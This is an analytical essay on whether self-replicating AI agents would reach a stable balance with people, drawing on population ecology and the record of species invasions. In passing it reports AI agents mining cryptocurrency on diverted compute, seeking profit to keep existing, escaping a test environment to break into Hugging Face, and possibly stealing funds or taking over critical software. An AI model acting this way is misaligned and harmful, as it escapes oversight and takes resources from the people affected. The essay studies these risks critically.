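# Would self-replicating AI settle into equilibrium? What ecological theory and the record of species invasions show

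## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A self-replicating AI agent is an AI system that can set up further running copies of itself, or further agents like itself, and obtain what they need to run. "Agent" here means a program built around a large language model that can carry out long tasks on its own by browsing the web, writing and running code, sending messages and sometimes spending money. Agents that multiplied outside anyone's control would form something like a biological population, with a birth whenever a copy starts and a death whenever one stops. Some writers infer from this likeness that AI populations should reach a balance people can live with, because no population of organisms grows forever and most species live beside others without wiping them out. Ecological theory and a long record of cases bear on this inference.

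### Copying, earning and taking

The core of a language model is its weights, a very large file of numbers fixed during training. Copying the file costs next to nothing. Running it takes specialised chips and electricity, known as "compute", and an agent that wants to keep running must pay for compute or take it from someone. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for the abilities needed for autonomous replication, divides the task into obtaining resources, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, copying them onto new compute, and persisting there for long periods. Obtaining resources and persisting keep an existing agent running, but the number of agents grows only when something starts another copy, either from stolen or freely available weights or by renting another instance from a company that sells access to the model.

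AI agents have gathered resources without copying themselves. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, describes one that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The writer Patrick McKenzie received an email from a sender who claimed to be an AI agent trying to earn a profit so that it could go on existing, and who complained that it is hard to get paid without a human identity (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI 183 Pre Post Mortem*, 2026). McKenzie passed the claims on without endorsing them. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026), points out in Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* (2026) that the weights stayed on OpenAI's own machines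 throughout. The agents made no copies of themselves and sought no replacement compute, so somebody could have shut them down as a last resort.

Ball borrows the term "self-sovereign" from the computer scientist Dawn Song for agents that decide what to do, pay for their own compute, move between providers and adapt as conditions change. A self-sovereign agent need not be rogue, in the sense of acting against what people want or permit, and it need not copy itself. If every agent did earn enough to set up one more each month, a single agent would become more than a million after twenty months. Each would need its own supply of compute, and Ball regards that running cost as the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI; most other limits would have to come from people. He does not estimate how many self-sovereign agents there will be. There could be few or a great many, depending on how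 profitable it is for them to operate independently.

An AI's ability to replicate is also different from its inclination to do so. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* that earlier studies of replication mostly instructed agents directly to copy themselves.

### Who expects a balance, and why

The simplest version of the claim comes from a reader's comment under the 2026 forum post *The Agentic Clusterfuck*. The post imagines a freely available agent that can earn a modest profit after covering its own compute costs. People would then have a reason to launch huge numbers of these agents, some of which would turn to scams and ransomware. The post gives about a 35% chance of something vaguely like this happening within a few years. The commenter expected crowding to lead to "some kind of equilibrium", because too many agents "will deprive each other of resources".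 The commenter did not claim that this equilibrium would be safe, and also predicted that a self-replicating worm driven by a language model would be loose by July 2027.

Another commenter made the crowding argument in economic terms. A lone agent would have to compete for work with copies of the same model owned by companies, which get their chips, storage and electricity more cheaply. Any firm could start a new worker for less than the lone agent spends to keep itself running, and criminal cartels could undercut it in illegal markets too. The commenter's argument implies that the independent population levels off close to zero, but it assumes that agents pay for compute, so it doesn't apply to one running on hijacked machines. A third participant, answering a remark about cyberattack and defence, said "There's no equilibrium", since attackers and defenders keep getting smarter and building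 new infrastructure. The two positions are compatible, because crowding can cap the number of agents at any given moment while the cap itself keeps changing.

A more ambitious argument deals with artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking, and grants that it may be misaligned, meaning that it may pursue goals its makers did not intend. The argument draws on evolutionary biology and game theory and predicts that relations between such an AI and humanity would end in mutualism, avoidance or indifference:

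- Under mutualism both sides gain. People could wipe out bees but protect them, because bees pollinate crops. An AI might similarly find human senses and labour cheaper to hire than to replace, or might keep people around in case they prove useful later.
- Under avoidance each side finds it cheaper to steer clear of the other than to fight. Swimmers and jellyfish hurt one another, yet nobody sets out to exterminate jellyfish. Campaigns of destruction also tend to grow costlier as they proceed, because the victims fight back.
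- Under indifference the stronger party pays the weaker no attention, as people pay none to plankton.

A very capable AI could destroy people more easily than a weak one could, but it could also avoid them or trade with them more easily. Capability by itself therefore favours none of these options, and the proponents conclude that the outcome should follow the pattern among living species, where coexistence is common. This conclusion is weak because it still matters which option becomes easiest. Not knowing the answer is a reason for wide uncertainty, not for expecting coexistence to be as common as it is among living species. The proponents also concede that people have driven rainforest species to extinction without any hostility, simply by using the land for something else, and that an indifferent AI could do the same to people. They accept too that mutualism might look like domestication,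 with humans as the livestock.

Joshua Achiam has made a more guarded case. He announced his appointment as OpenAI's chief futurist, a role covering AI safety, policy and long-term strategy, in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* (2026). He left in July 2026, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) reprints his farewell message. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's blog post *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026) includes his remarks on rogue AI and still gives him the OpenAI title, although he had left by then. Achiam would not be surprised if a few rogue AIs already existed, but he expects those to be incompetent and short-lived unless people support them. He expects many within a few years, and he calls it wishful thinking to rely purely on containing or aligning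 them. Yet he guesses that the result will be far less catastrophic than people now predict: "'Loss of control' is not a binary, it's a matter of degree." He thinks the important question is how much coercive power such AIs would have.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had already developed such a scale. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts cases into three degrees by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Grading outcomes does not make the mild ones more likely, and the blogger who quoted Achiam disagreed with him on this point. The blogger argued that payments, power grids, air traffic control and hospitals all run on software, so agents that took over the software would have a lot of coercive power. If that is right, even a small, stable population could do enormous damage, and the number of agents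 would be a poor measure of the danger.

Describing AI in ecological terms also doesn't commit anyone to expecting a good outcome. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted that machines would succeed humanity, told a recent interviewer that AIs will "have to co-evolve with each other and with whatever else is around". In the same profile, which Mowshowitz discusses, he says that "no species lasts forever".

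### Four steps, each of which can fail

These writers hope for a benign equilibrium, a stable balance in which people survive in acceptable numbers and conditions. Getting there takes four steps.

1. **Growth stops.** Something halts the increase in AI agents. In a finite world something eventually must, but the halt could come after the agents have taken most of what people depend on.
2. **Numbers hold steady.** A population that has stopped growing may crash, or swing between glut and scarcity, or start growing again when somebody builds more data centres.
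3. **People persist.** The steady state has to include a human population above zero.
4. **People persist in acceptable conditions.** Chickens are among the most numerous birds on Earth, and few people would choose the life of a battery hen.

The comment about agents depriving each other of resources supports the first step and perhaps the second. It does not support the third, since agents that compete hard with one another may compete just as hard with people. The reply that there is no equilibrium is an objection to the second step. Achiam and the proponents of mutualism are mainly concerned with the third and fourth, and could be right about them even if population numbers never settled.

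A small example shows how the first two steps can succeed while the third fails. In population theory an equilibrium is a state in which population sizes no longer change, and nothing in that definition excludes a size of zero. Suppose that people and AI agents live off one shared supply and that each member of either population uses one unit of it. People increase while the two populations together number fewer than 100, and decline above that. The agents can manage on a thinner supply and go on increasing until the total reaches 200. Write *P* for the number of people, *A* for the number of agents, and *r* and *s* for the rates at which each would grow with no crowding at all:

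$$\frac{dP}{dt} = rP\left(1-\frac{P+A}{100}\right) \qquad\qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = sA\left(1-\frac{P+A}{200}\right)$$

Neither population changes in three situations: when there are no people or agents, when there are 100 people and no agents, and when there are 200 agents and no people. If one agent is added to the 100 people, the total becomes 101. That is slightly above the limit for people, so they begin to decline, but only about half the limit for agents, so they multiply. The total then stays between 100 and 200, so the number of people keeps falling toward 0 and the number of agents keeps rising toward 200, where both hold steady.

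An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. The world of 100 people is unstable, because adding one agent moves the system away from it permanently. The world of 200 agents, with no people, is the only stable equilibrium of these equations. If a few people were added back, their number would shrink at rate *r*, because the total is already twice what they can tolerate. The figures are invented, and real people and real agents would not live off one identical supply, but the example shows that "it will reach equilibrium" and "we will be all right" are separate claims.

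Homeostasis is a stronger notion than equilibrium or stability. It means active regulation that keeps a condition within limits, as the human body keeps its temperature near 37°C by sweating when hot and shivering when cold. The example has no such regulation. The number of agents levels off because they run short of resources, and no process counteracts a fall in the human population. Anyone who says that a world of people and AI agents would regulate itself needs to explain what would detect changes and correct them.

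The argument from bees and jellyfish uses "equilibrium" in yet another sense, from game theory, to mean a situation in which no party would gain by changing its strategy. Population sizes can still change. A logging company and a forest beetle may both have nothing to gain from changing their behavior while the beetle's numbers fall every year. From here on, "equilibrium" has its population meaning.

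### Newcomers and residents

The remaining terms come from the study of introduced species, which are species that people have carried, on purpose or by accident, to new places. A newcomer is a population arriving where it was absent, and a resident is a population already living there. A newcomer is established once it sustains itself without further arrivals. A plant that sprouts every spring beside a grain terminal is not established if it would vanish when the shipments stopped. Achiam expects present-day rogue AIs to die out without human support, which would make them newcomers that are not established. A newcomer is invasive when it is established and spreads widely. Some definitions, including the one in United States federal policy, also require harm or likely harm, so any statistic about how often invasions happen depends on the definition used.

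Introduced species are the natural test of the claim because they too are replicators entering a system that did not develop with them. Ball likewise compares the arrival of self-sovereign agents to "the introduction of a new species into an ecosystem". Species that have lived together for thousands of years are a misleading sample because it leaves out every pair in which one eliminated the other. Biologists can observe an introduction from the moment of arrival, before the outcome is known, and they have followed enough introductions to record failures as well as successes. The comparison is imperfect. People build AI agents and train them largely on human writing, so the agents are less foreign to the system they enter than a snake arriving in a cargo hold, and people can still alter that system. On the other hand, an agent, unlike a snake, could copy itself in minutes and revise its own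 methods. In both cases, though, the residents have no history of living with the newcomer, and any defences they have evolved or built were for other threats.

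## What stops a population growing, and whether it then holds steady

A population of self-replicating AIs can't grow forever on finite resources. If one agent and its copies doubled in number every month, and each needed a chip drawing one kilowatt, after forty months they would need roughly fifty times the power humanity now uses. Something would stop the growth well before then, but the population might not hold steady afterwards, as the standard equation for crowded growth helps to show.

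### Logistic growth

With unlimited resources, a population of size *N* grows in proportion to its size, at a rate *rN*, where *r* is births minus deaths per member. Crowding lowers growth per member. The simplest assumption is that each additional member lowers it by the same amount, so that it falls in a straight line from *r* in an empty world to zero at some size *K*. The formula for that line is *r*(1 − *N*/*K*). Multiplying it by the number of members gives the logistic equation:

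$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

*K* is the carrying capacity, the population that the available resources can sustain. The term in brackets expresses density dependence, the effect of a population's size on its own growth rate. At a tenth of *K*, members multiply at 90% of their full rate. At *K* they only replace themselves, and above *K* they die faster than they reproduce. A population slightly below *K* therefore grows towards it and one slightly above shrinks towards it, which makes *K* a stable equilibrium. In animal populations, hunger, disease or a shortage of nesting sites slows growth. Growth among AI agents might slow because pay falls as more of them offer the same services, or because compute becomes more expensive.

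Suppose there is enough compute for a million agents, and one agent starts copying itself at a rate that would double the population every month. After ten months there are about a thousand agents, and crowding has slowed their growth by only 0.1%. They pass a tenth of the million-agent ceiling in month 17, half around month 20 and 99% in month 27. Nearly all the slowing happens in the last third of that period. Someone counting agents in month ten would see steady doubling and could not tell from the counts whether the ceiling was a million or a billion.

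The smooth approach to *K* also depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. In the logistic equation, growth responds to crowding instantly.

### Overshoot, cycles and chaos

Many insects breed once a year and die before their offspring hatch. Next year's number then depends on this year's crowding, and the population has no chance to adjust in between. The ecologist Robert May (1976), in *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics*, explored about the simplest equation for such a population, the logistic map:

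$$X_{t+1} = aX_t(1-X_t)$$

Here *X* is the population as a fraction of the size at which crowding would leave no offspring, and *a* is the factor by which a very sparse population multiplies in one generation. If *a* is above 1, the population exactly replaces itself at one size, 1 − 1/*a*, but whether it settles there depends on *a*.

| Growth factor *a* | What happens in the long run | Values of *X* |
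|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Dies out | 0 |
| 2.0 | Settles smoothly | 0.50 |
| 2.8 | Settles after ever smaller swings | 0.64 |
| 3.2 | Alternates between two sizes | 0.80, 0.51 |
| 3.5 | Repeats every four generations | 0.38, 0.83, 0.50, 0.88 |
| 3.9 | Chaos, with no lasting pattern | from 0.50: 0.98, 0.10, 0.34, 0.87, 0.44, 0.96 ... |

In the row for 3.2, the population repeatedly jumps over its balance point of 0.69. At 0.80 it is crowded, and each member leaves only 0.64 offspring on average, so the next generation falls to 0.51. At that size there is plenty of room, so each member leaves about 1.56 offspring and the population returns to 0.80.

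The equilibrium is stable only while *a* is between 1 and 3. Above 3 the population cycles, first over two generations and then over four, eight, sixteen and so on. Chaos begins at about 3.57, interrupted by narrow ranges of *a* that produce regular cycles. Chaos means that two populations that start almost equal end up following quite different paths, even though the rule contains no randomness. Long-range prediction therefore fails even for someone who knows the rule exactly. Above 4 the overshoot can be so large that the population dies out. Resources are limited in every row of the table, but fast growth combined with a late response makes the equilibrium unstable.

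Populations that grow continuously can also overshoot if crowding slows growth only after a delay. Suppose growth today depends on how crowded the population was a time τ ago. When the population first reaches *K*, it keeps growing because its growth rate still depends on the earlier, smaller population. Numbers later fall, and they keep falling below *K* because the growth rate then depends on crowding that has already ended. For the logistic equation, the outcome depends on *r* multiplied by τ. Below about 0.37 the population levels off smoothly, between 0.37 and 1.57 it swings and then settles, and above 1.57 the swings never die away. A herd growing by a third each year would cycle permanently only if the delay exceeded about five and a half years. For agents that double every month, a delay of ten weeks would be enough.

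Wild populations are often steadier than these equations allow. May described an exercise that fitted a similar equation to data on 24 natural and four laboratory populations. Most of the natural ones fell in the stable range, while the laboratory ones tended towards cycles or chaos, perhaps because a laboratory lacks many ordinary causes of death. The natural population with the strongest swings was the Colorado potato beetle, which May pointed out had no long evolutionary history with the crop it eats. That would fit the idea that newcomers are less steady than long-standing residents, but this is only one species, and May called the whole comparison tentative because no species really lives alone. He also noted that in the usual equations for competing species, one or two species always settle to steady numbers, though one of them may go extinct. With three or more, such as people and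 two rival kinds of AI agent, almost any behaviour is possible.

### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

In August 1944 the United States Coast Guard released 24 female and five male reindeer on St Matthew, an island of 128 square miles in the Bering Sea. The island had thick mats of lichen, which reindeer eat in winter, and no wolves. The staff of the island's radio station soon left, and nobody has lived there since. The biologist David Klein counted 1,350 reindeer in 1957, 6,000 in 1963 and 42 in 1966, as he reported in *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (1968).

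The herd's growth slowed before the crash but did not stop. It grew by an average of 34% a year up to 1957, according to the Alaska Game Commission's *Caribou Management studies* (1958), and the next two counts imply growth of about 28% a year from then until 1963. By 1963, adult females weighed 38% less than in 1957 and adult males 43% less, and lichens had almost vanished from the winter diet. Klein estimated that the herd was still growing by about 17% a year, down from about 29% in 1957. The next winter brought record snow to neighbouring islands. The bones Klein later examined had no marrow fat, a sign of starvation. Only one male survived, and it had abnormal antlers and was probably infertile. The remaining animals died out over the next decade or so, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*.

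The reindeer on St Matthew Island were eating slow-growing lichen that had built up over many years. Births and deaths depended on how well the animals were eating at the time, and they could eat well until the lichen was nearly gone. The herd therefore grew far past what the island could feed year after year, and its grazing lowered that limit. Decades later, St Matthew still had much less lichen than nearby Hall Island, which was ungrazed, and much of the new growth was of kinds that reindeer do not favour.

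Biologists disagree about how much overgrazing contributed to the crash. Klein blamed a combination of food shortage and weather. Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, argue that the herd was not on the verge of collapse in 1963, and that bad weather can devastate reindeer even where food is not scarce overall. If they are right, the island is a weaker example of overshoot, but it still doesn't show a population settling into balance, because a thriving herd lost 99% of its members in what was probably one winter. Klein also thought such crashes were typical of islands, where simple ecosystems offer few other checks on numbers. A mainland herd would have faced wolves and could have moved elsewhere.

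Reindeer can live off their fat for a while when food runs out, but an AI agent that cannot pay for its server may stop within the hour. That quick response favours a steady population. However, agents can also hold reserves. A hoard of stolen cryptocurrency would work much as the lichen did, supporting growth that current earnings could not, until the money ran out.

### How often newcomers boom and bust

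Ecologists disagree about how often introduced species go through boom and bust, multiplying at first and then declining. Popular books make the pattern sound reassuring, and one quoted by Strayer and co-authors says that newcomers "settle down and become model eco-citizens". Simberloff and Gibbons (2004), in *Now You See them, Now you don't!*, concluded that spontaneous crashes were a minor phenomenon. They searched for introduced populations that had fallen by at least 90% in less than 30 years, and found that large populations occasionally collapse but that only a few species, including the giant African snail and Canadian pondweed, do so repeatedly. Several other famous collapses may have been low points in a recurring cycle, and some were probably caused by a competitor that people introduced later.

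*Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 56 papers on the subject. Because all the papers were about boom and bust, the review cannot show how often introduced species go through it, but it does show that the evidence is thin. Among the 29 studies that reported how far the population fell, the fall was 90% or more in 16 and less than 75% in nine. Only 16 of the 56 papers demonstrated a cause, and most of the others only guessed at one.

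The usual way of measuring a bust is also faulty. Researchers compare the highest count on record with a later low. Any population that fluctuates has a highest year, and lower years nearly always follow it, so the method finds busts where there are none. Strayer and colleagues confirmed this with simulated populations that had levelled off. They also cite a study of non-native birds that used a stricter test and allowed for counting errors. It defined a collapse as a fall of at least 90% within ten years of the peak, lasting three years or more, and excluded declines caused by hunting or control. Of 68 populations in Hawaii, Puerto Rico, Los Angeles and Miami, 16 collapsed. Native Hawaiian birds in decline collapsed at a broadly similar rate, so the collapses may have had little to do with the birds being non-native.

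*Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa* (Oro and Tirabassi, 2026) gives a much higher figure. It uses 40 years of counts of 47 waterbird species that recolonised 53 Spanish wetlands after legal protection improved conditions there. Oro and Tirabassi smoothed each series, divided it into periods with different average numbers and labelled it boom and bust if those averages rose to a peak and then fell. Of the 102 series for abundant birds, 77% met that test, but only 13 series met a stricter definition, with a baseline below ten breeding pairs, a peak above 50 pairs and a final level less than half the peak. These were native species returning to places they had lived before, so the percentages may not apply to species new to an area. The most useful finding for the equilibrium claim may be that the numbers of most species were still far from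 steady after 40 years, or three to eight generations.

By the strict tests, about one bird population in eight in Spain and one in four in the American counts had a severe bust, though the two definitions differ too much for a close comparison. Results for river animals are also mixed. *Invasion impacts and dynamics of a European‐wide introduced species* tracked the New Zealand mud snail at 306 European sites between 1979 and 2020 and found that 59% of the populations followed a curve consistent with a boom and then a rapid decline. *Understanding the complex dynamics of zebra mussel invasions* analysed 178 series from nine European countries and found no significant overall trend in the mussel's numbers, but many local booms and busts could have cancelled each other out in the average.

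What happens after a decline depends partly on its cause. Some invaders use up or spoil what they depend on. Strayer and colleagues describe smooth cordgrass in the Yangtze estuary, which spread for about five years and then declined as it trapped sediment and raised the ground beneath it. Invading earthworms in North America may dwindle once they have eaten the forest's store of fallen leaves. Other invaders are replaced. The zebra mussel often crashes because a close relative, the quagga mussel, arrives later and displaces it. In the Great Lakes, that replacement greatly increased the total number of mussels. Something similar could happen if a newer AI model took over the work and servers of an older one. In other cases people poisoned, trapped or harvested the invader, so we can't tell from those declines whether it would have declined on its own.

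### Populations that raise their own ceiling

So far *K* has been fixed or falling. Humans have spent most of their history raising it, by clearing land, breeding crops and making fertiliser. In 1995 the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen published a model of this process in the journal *Science*. It has two equations, one for the population *P* and one for the carrying capacity *K*:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = rP(K-P) \qquad\qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = c\,\frac{dP}{dt}$$

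The first is logistic growth in a slightly different form. The second makes capacity change whenever the population does, and *c* is the amount of capacity that each additional person adds. Start with 10 people and room for 100:

- If *c* is 0, the population levels off at 100.
- If *c* is 0.5, each person makes room for half of another, and the population levels off at 190. At 0.9 it reaches 910.
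- If *c* is exactly 1, there are always 90 places to spare, and the population grows exponentially without limit.
- If *c* is above 1, the spare room widens as the population grows, and growth becomes faster than exponential.
- If *c* is negative, each addition destroys some capacity. At −0.5 the population stops at 70. The reindeer were in this position, with a delay on top.

No real population could keep *c* at 1 or above for ever. Cohen suggested that *c* falls as the population grows, because each person has a smaller share of the Earth's resources to work with. He set *c* equal to a constant divided by *P*. The population can then grow faster than exponentially at first, but capacity rises more and more slowly and the population eventually reaches it. This roughly matches the human record, in which growth sped up over centuries and has slowed since the 1960s.

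For AI agents, *c* would be the number of further agents that could run on the compute added by one more agent. An agent that pays the full cost of its server gives a data-centre company a reason to build another like it. As long as agents can earn that much and companies can expand, *c* stays close to 1 and there is no fixed ceiling for the population to settle at. The prediction that agents will "deprive each other of resources" assumes a fixed supply. An agent on a hijacked machine adds nothing to the supply, and if it prompts owners to secure other machines, its *c* is negative. Agents that outbid a hospital or a bank for existing servers raise their own ceiling by leaving less compute for other users.

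Growth of this kind would still run into limits, including the supply of chips and electricity and the amount of work that anyone will pay for. It would probably also be uneven, because copying an agent takes minutes and building a power station takes years. Agents could quickly fill the available compute, hold steady for a while and then surge when new capacity opens. Anyone who saw only the flat stretch might wrongly conclude that the population had reached its natural level.

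Quiet periods have misled people about introduced species too. *The impacts of biological invasions* describes an analysis of 197 non-native plants that became markedly invasive after lags of between three and 140 years.

### Collapse before or after the damage

Even if a population were sure to collapse, that would be reassuring only if the collapse came early enough. In 1960 two pairs of wolves arrived on Coronation Island in Alaska, where deer were plentiful and had no large predators. The wolves increased to 13 within four years, but by 1968 only one was left. Klein's *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska* reports that they had meanwhile reduced the deer to a few areas of rough ground and dense cover. The wolves declined because they had eaten most of the deer. When a newcomer consumes the residents or the resources they need, its crash may mean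 that the damage is already done.

Simberloff and Gibbons warn for this reason against leaving a harmful species alone in the hope that it will crash. The study of European mud snails estimated that their impact peaked about two decades after the first recorded sighting. Early effects are a poor guide to later ones, since Soto (2024), in *Divergent temporal responses of native macroinvertebrate communities*, found that newcomers' effects on Europe's freshwater invertebrates were often benign in the first five years. Strayer and colleagues note that researchers can usually confirm a bust only several years after it happens, because it is hard to tell from an ordinary bad year.

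The harm an invading species does is not always proportional to its numbers. In the Hudson River, zebra mussels at first sharply reduced the tiny animals that drift in the water. Those animals later recovered without a matching decline in the number of mussels, apparently because the mussels had become smaller. Resident species can therefore get some relief even if the invader's population doesn't crash. But if the invader has already removed something that grows back slowly or not at all, the harm can continue after its population crashes.

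A crash among AI agents would be less final than one among wolves, because a stored copy of the weights needs no food and could start a new population once compute became cheap again. The agents could also do lasting damage before the crash. If they emptied bank accounts for six months and then ran out of servers, their decline would be a textbook bust, but it would not return the stolen money.

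## Whether ecosystems regulate themselves

St Matthew Island had little besides reindeer and lichen, and Klein thought such simple places were especially prone to crashes. A population that would overshoot on its own might hold steady in a richer system, where competitors, enemies and partners all restrain its growth. Ecologists have largely given up this idea as a general law, though people have believed something like it about the living world for well over two thousand years.

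### The balance of nature

Herodotus asked in the fifth century BC why predators had not eaten all their prey, and decided that the gods had made predators slow to breed. The historian Frank Egerton traced the idea of a balance of nature from ancient Greece to modern ecology in a 1973 survey. Cooper (2010) points out in *Must There Be a Balance of Nature?* that most of the writers in that history assumed the balance without explicitly describing it.

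*The "Balance of Nature"* (Simberloff, 2014) describes how the idea of a natural balance lost credibility. Fossils of unknown animals were an early problem, since a divinely balanced world should not lose species. The naturalist John Ray suggested that living specimens would turn up in unexplored places. Around 1855 Alfred Russel Wallace, who later arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, wrote in his notebook that he saw only a struggle in which one species often exterminates another, and asked, "Where is the balance?" Charles Elton, a founder of animal ecology, wrote in 1930 that the balance of nature "does not exist, and perhaps never has existed", because animal numbers vary constantly and irregularly.

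Wallace's question also showed that nobody could say what an unbalanced nature would look like. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon held that whenever a species became too common, weather, predators or hunger would reduce its numbers again. On that account, a plague of locusts and a year without one are equally good signs of balance. Simberloff concludes that the phrase "balance of nature" means too many things to explain anything.

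Mathematical ecologists kept a related but more precise idea, equilibrium. *The Equilibrium Conundrum* (Grainger, Stark and colleagues, 2025) attributes the popularity of equilibrium partly to the early theorists' training in physics and partly to convenience, because equations are much easier to solve for a system at rest. The team found no study across many kinds of animal that set out to measure how often populations are at equilibrium. Some studies of related questions find that chaos is rare, and others that it is common. The team also read 50 widely cited tests of theories that assume equilibrium. Fewer than half mentioned the assumption, and only nine reported observing that the system, or some stand-in for it, was at equilibrium. That is few given the team's broad definition, which counts a population as being at equilibrium even if it cycles, as long as its average and variability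 stay the same.

The public still believes in the balance of nature, and so do American undergraduates who have just taken an ecology course, as Zimmerman and Cuddington found in *Ambiguous, circular and polysemous*. The ecologist Kim Cuddington told National Geographic that people use the phrase to mean either a balance so delicate that anything can upset it or one so powerful that it corrects every disturbance, and that both ideas are wrong. The hope that AI agents will settle into equilibrium with us depends on the second idea.

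### Steady totals, changing members

The old idea of self-regulation is partly right, because crowding does limit some populations. Henderson and Magurran (2014), in *Direct evidence that density-dependent regulation underpins the temporal stability of abundant species*, analysed monthly counts of 81 fish species over 33 years. They found that the most common species varied least in number, because their growth slowed when they were numerous. The many rare species that appeared only intermittently varied most.

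The total population of a community is also steadier than the populations of its individual species. If 25 equally common species each vary by 50% around their own average, and do so independently, their combined number varies by only 10%, because independent ups and downs partly cancel. This requires no regulation. *Biodiversity stabilizes plant communities through statistical-averaging effects rather than compensatory dynamics* attributes the steadiness of plant communities mainly to this averaging, rather than to one species expanding to fill the gap left by another. *Species Accumulation Stabilizes the Synchronous Responses to the Environment of Vertebrate Communities* examined 124 communities of mammals, birds and reptiles. Their species mostly rose and fell together, which makes totals less steady, yet communities with more species still had steadier totals.

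The species in an ecosystem can change quickly even when their total number stays steady. *Cross-continental analysis of coastal biodiversity change* found no average year-to-year change in the number of species across 66 series of counts from coastal waters, although 29% of the species present were exchanged each year. *Widespread declines of formerly common species reshape local assemblages over time* reports a similar pattern on a larger scale, in which once-common species declined while measures of diversity barely changed.

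An experiment in the Arizona desert shows that an ecosystem function can recover without the species that used to perform it. In 1977, ecologists fenced kangaroo rats out of several plots. For almost 20 years, the other rodents left much of the seed uneaten. In 1995, a pocket mouse that was new to the site moved in, and Morgan Ernest and James Brown reported in *Science* in 2001 that it had made up almost completely for the missing kangaroo rats. Someone who measured only total seed consumption would have concluded that the ecosystem was back to normal, even though the kangaroo rats were still fenced out. An economy could likewise maintain its output while AI agents replaced the people who had produced it.

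### May's criterion

By the 1950s many ecologists thought that complexity made ecosystems stable. Elton was sceptical about the balance of nature, but he noted that models with one predator and one prey fluctuate conspicuously and inferred that systems with more species should be more stable, according to *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems*. Robert May, whose logistic map is discussed above, tested the idea mathematically in 1972.

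May imagined an ecosystem resting at an equilibrium and asked whether it would return there after a small disturbance. Four quantities decide the answer:

- *S* is the number of species.
- *C*, the connectance, is the chance that one species directly affects another.
- *σ* is the typical strength of those effects. May drew each effect at random, with harmful and helpful ones equally likely, and *σ* is their standard deviation.
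- *d* is the strength of self-limitation, the rate at which each species would return to its equilibrium size if nothing else affected it.

For a large system, the equilibrium is almost certainly stable if

$$\sigma\sqrt{SC} < d$$

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is larger than the right. Roughly speaking, each species receives pushes from about *SC* others. The pushes are random in direction and partly cancel, so their combined size grows only with the square root of their number. The system settles if self-limitation is stronger than this combined push.

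If *σ* = 0.5, *C* = 0.1 and *d* = 1, then with 20 species the left side is 0.5 × √2, or 0.71, and the system is stable. With 40 species it is 1, equal to *d*. With 80 it is 1.41, so the system moves away from its equilibrium after even a slight disturbance and may lose species. More species, more links or stronger effects make the system less stable, contrary to what Elton had inferred.

Yet tropical forests and coral reefs exist. May offered the random system as a baseline, and *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) quotes his hope that it would prompt ecologists to look for the "devious strategies of nature" that keep real systems going. One such strategy is the kind of relation between species. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) reworks the calculation for particular relations. With the numbers above, a random system becomes unstable at 41 species,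 and one made up entirely of predators and prey at 303. Predator-prey systems can be larger because each pair contains a correction: more hares feed more lynxes, which then reduce the hares. A mixture of competitors and mutualists becomes unstable at only 15 species. If two species help each other, a rise in one raises the other, which raises the first again, and nothing in the pair stops it. Mutualism with AI agents may be desirable, but in these models mutualism needs strong self-limitation to be stable.

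Real ecosystems match the theory only loosely. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues, 2016) analysed 116 food webs from around the world and found that webs with more species, more links or stronger effects were neither more nor less stable. The main reason was that most of the effects were very weak and only a few were strong. Replacing this pattern with a bell curve made complex webs less stable, as May had predicted. Allesina and Tang had found that weak effects on their own make predator–prey systems less stable, but suggested that weak effects combined with realistic structure might explain why real webs last. The 116 webs are not independent evidence of equilibrium, because the method used to build them assumes it. The study also had no measurements of self-limitation.

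Real food webs, however, can be stable only if most of their species limit themselves strongly, according to work described in *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a review of the theory. *Competitive hierarchies in bryozoan assemblages mitigate network instability* examined 30 networks of bryozoans, small colonial animals that overgrow one another on the sea floor. It calculated that all 30 were unstable because competition between species outweighed the species' self-limitation.

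Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, reworks the problem without random matrices and disputes May's broad conclusion. *Fragmentation is a diversity ratchet* (2026) objects that stability near a fixed point is the wrong test, because predators and prey can cycle indefinitely without either dying out. It also points out that real ecosystems evolved over a long time. Any stabilising pattern they have therefore developed among the species now in them, and a newcomer had no part in forming it.

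May also assumed an equilibrium at which every species was present, but such an equilibrium need not exist. The earlier example of 100 people and 200 agents has none, so fine tuning near equilibrium could not save the people.

Allesina and Tang note that their criteria apply to any system of differential equations at equilibrium, not just ecosystems. An AI agent that can trade, write software and do office work would directly affect many more parts of an economy than most species affect in a forest. If such agents added links and strengthened effects without any increase in self-limitation, the economy would be less likely to be stable under these criteria. This is a reason to doubt that complexity will protect us, but it is not a forecast of collapse, because an economy is not a random matrix either.

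### Gaia and Daisyworld

The most ambitious claim of self-regulation is the Gaia hypothesis, that living things together keep the Earth's air and climate fit for life. The chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed it in the 1970s. The sun has brightened by roughly 30% since the Earth formed, yet the planet has had liquid water for most of that time. Critics asked how natural selection could produce such regulation, since it favors organisms that leave more offspring, whatever their effect on the climate.

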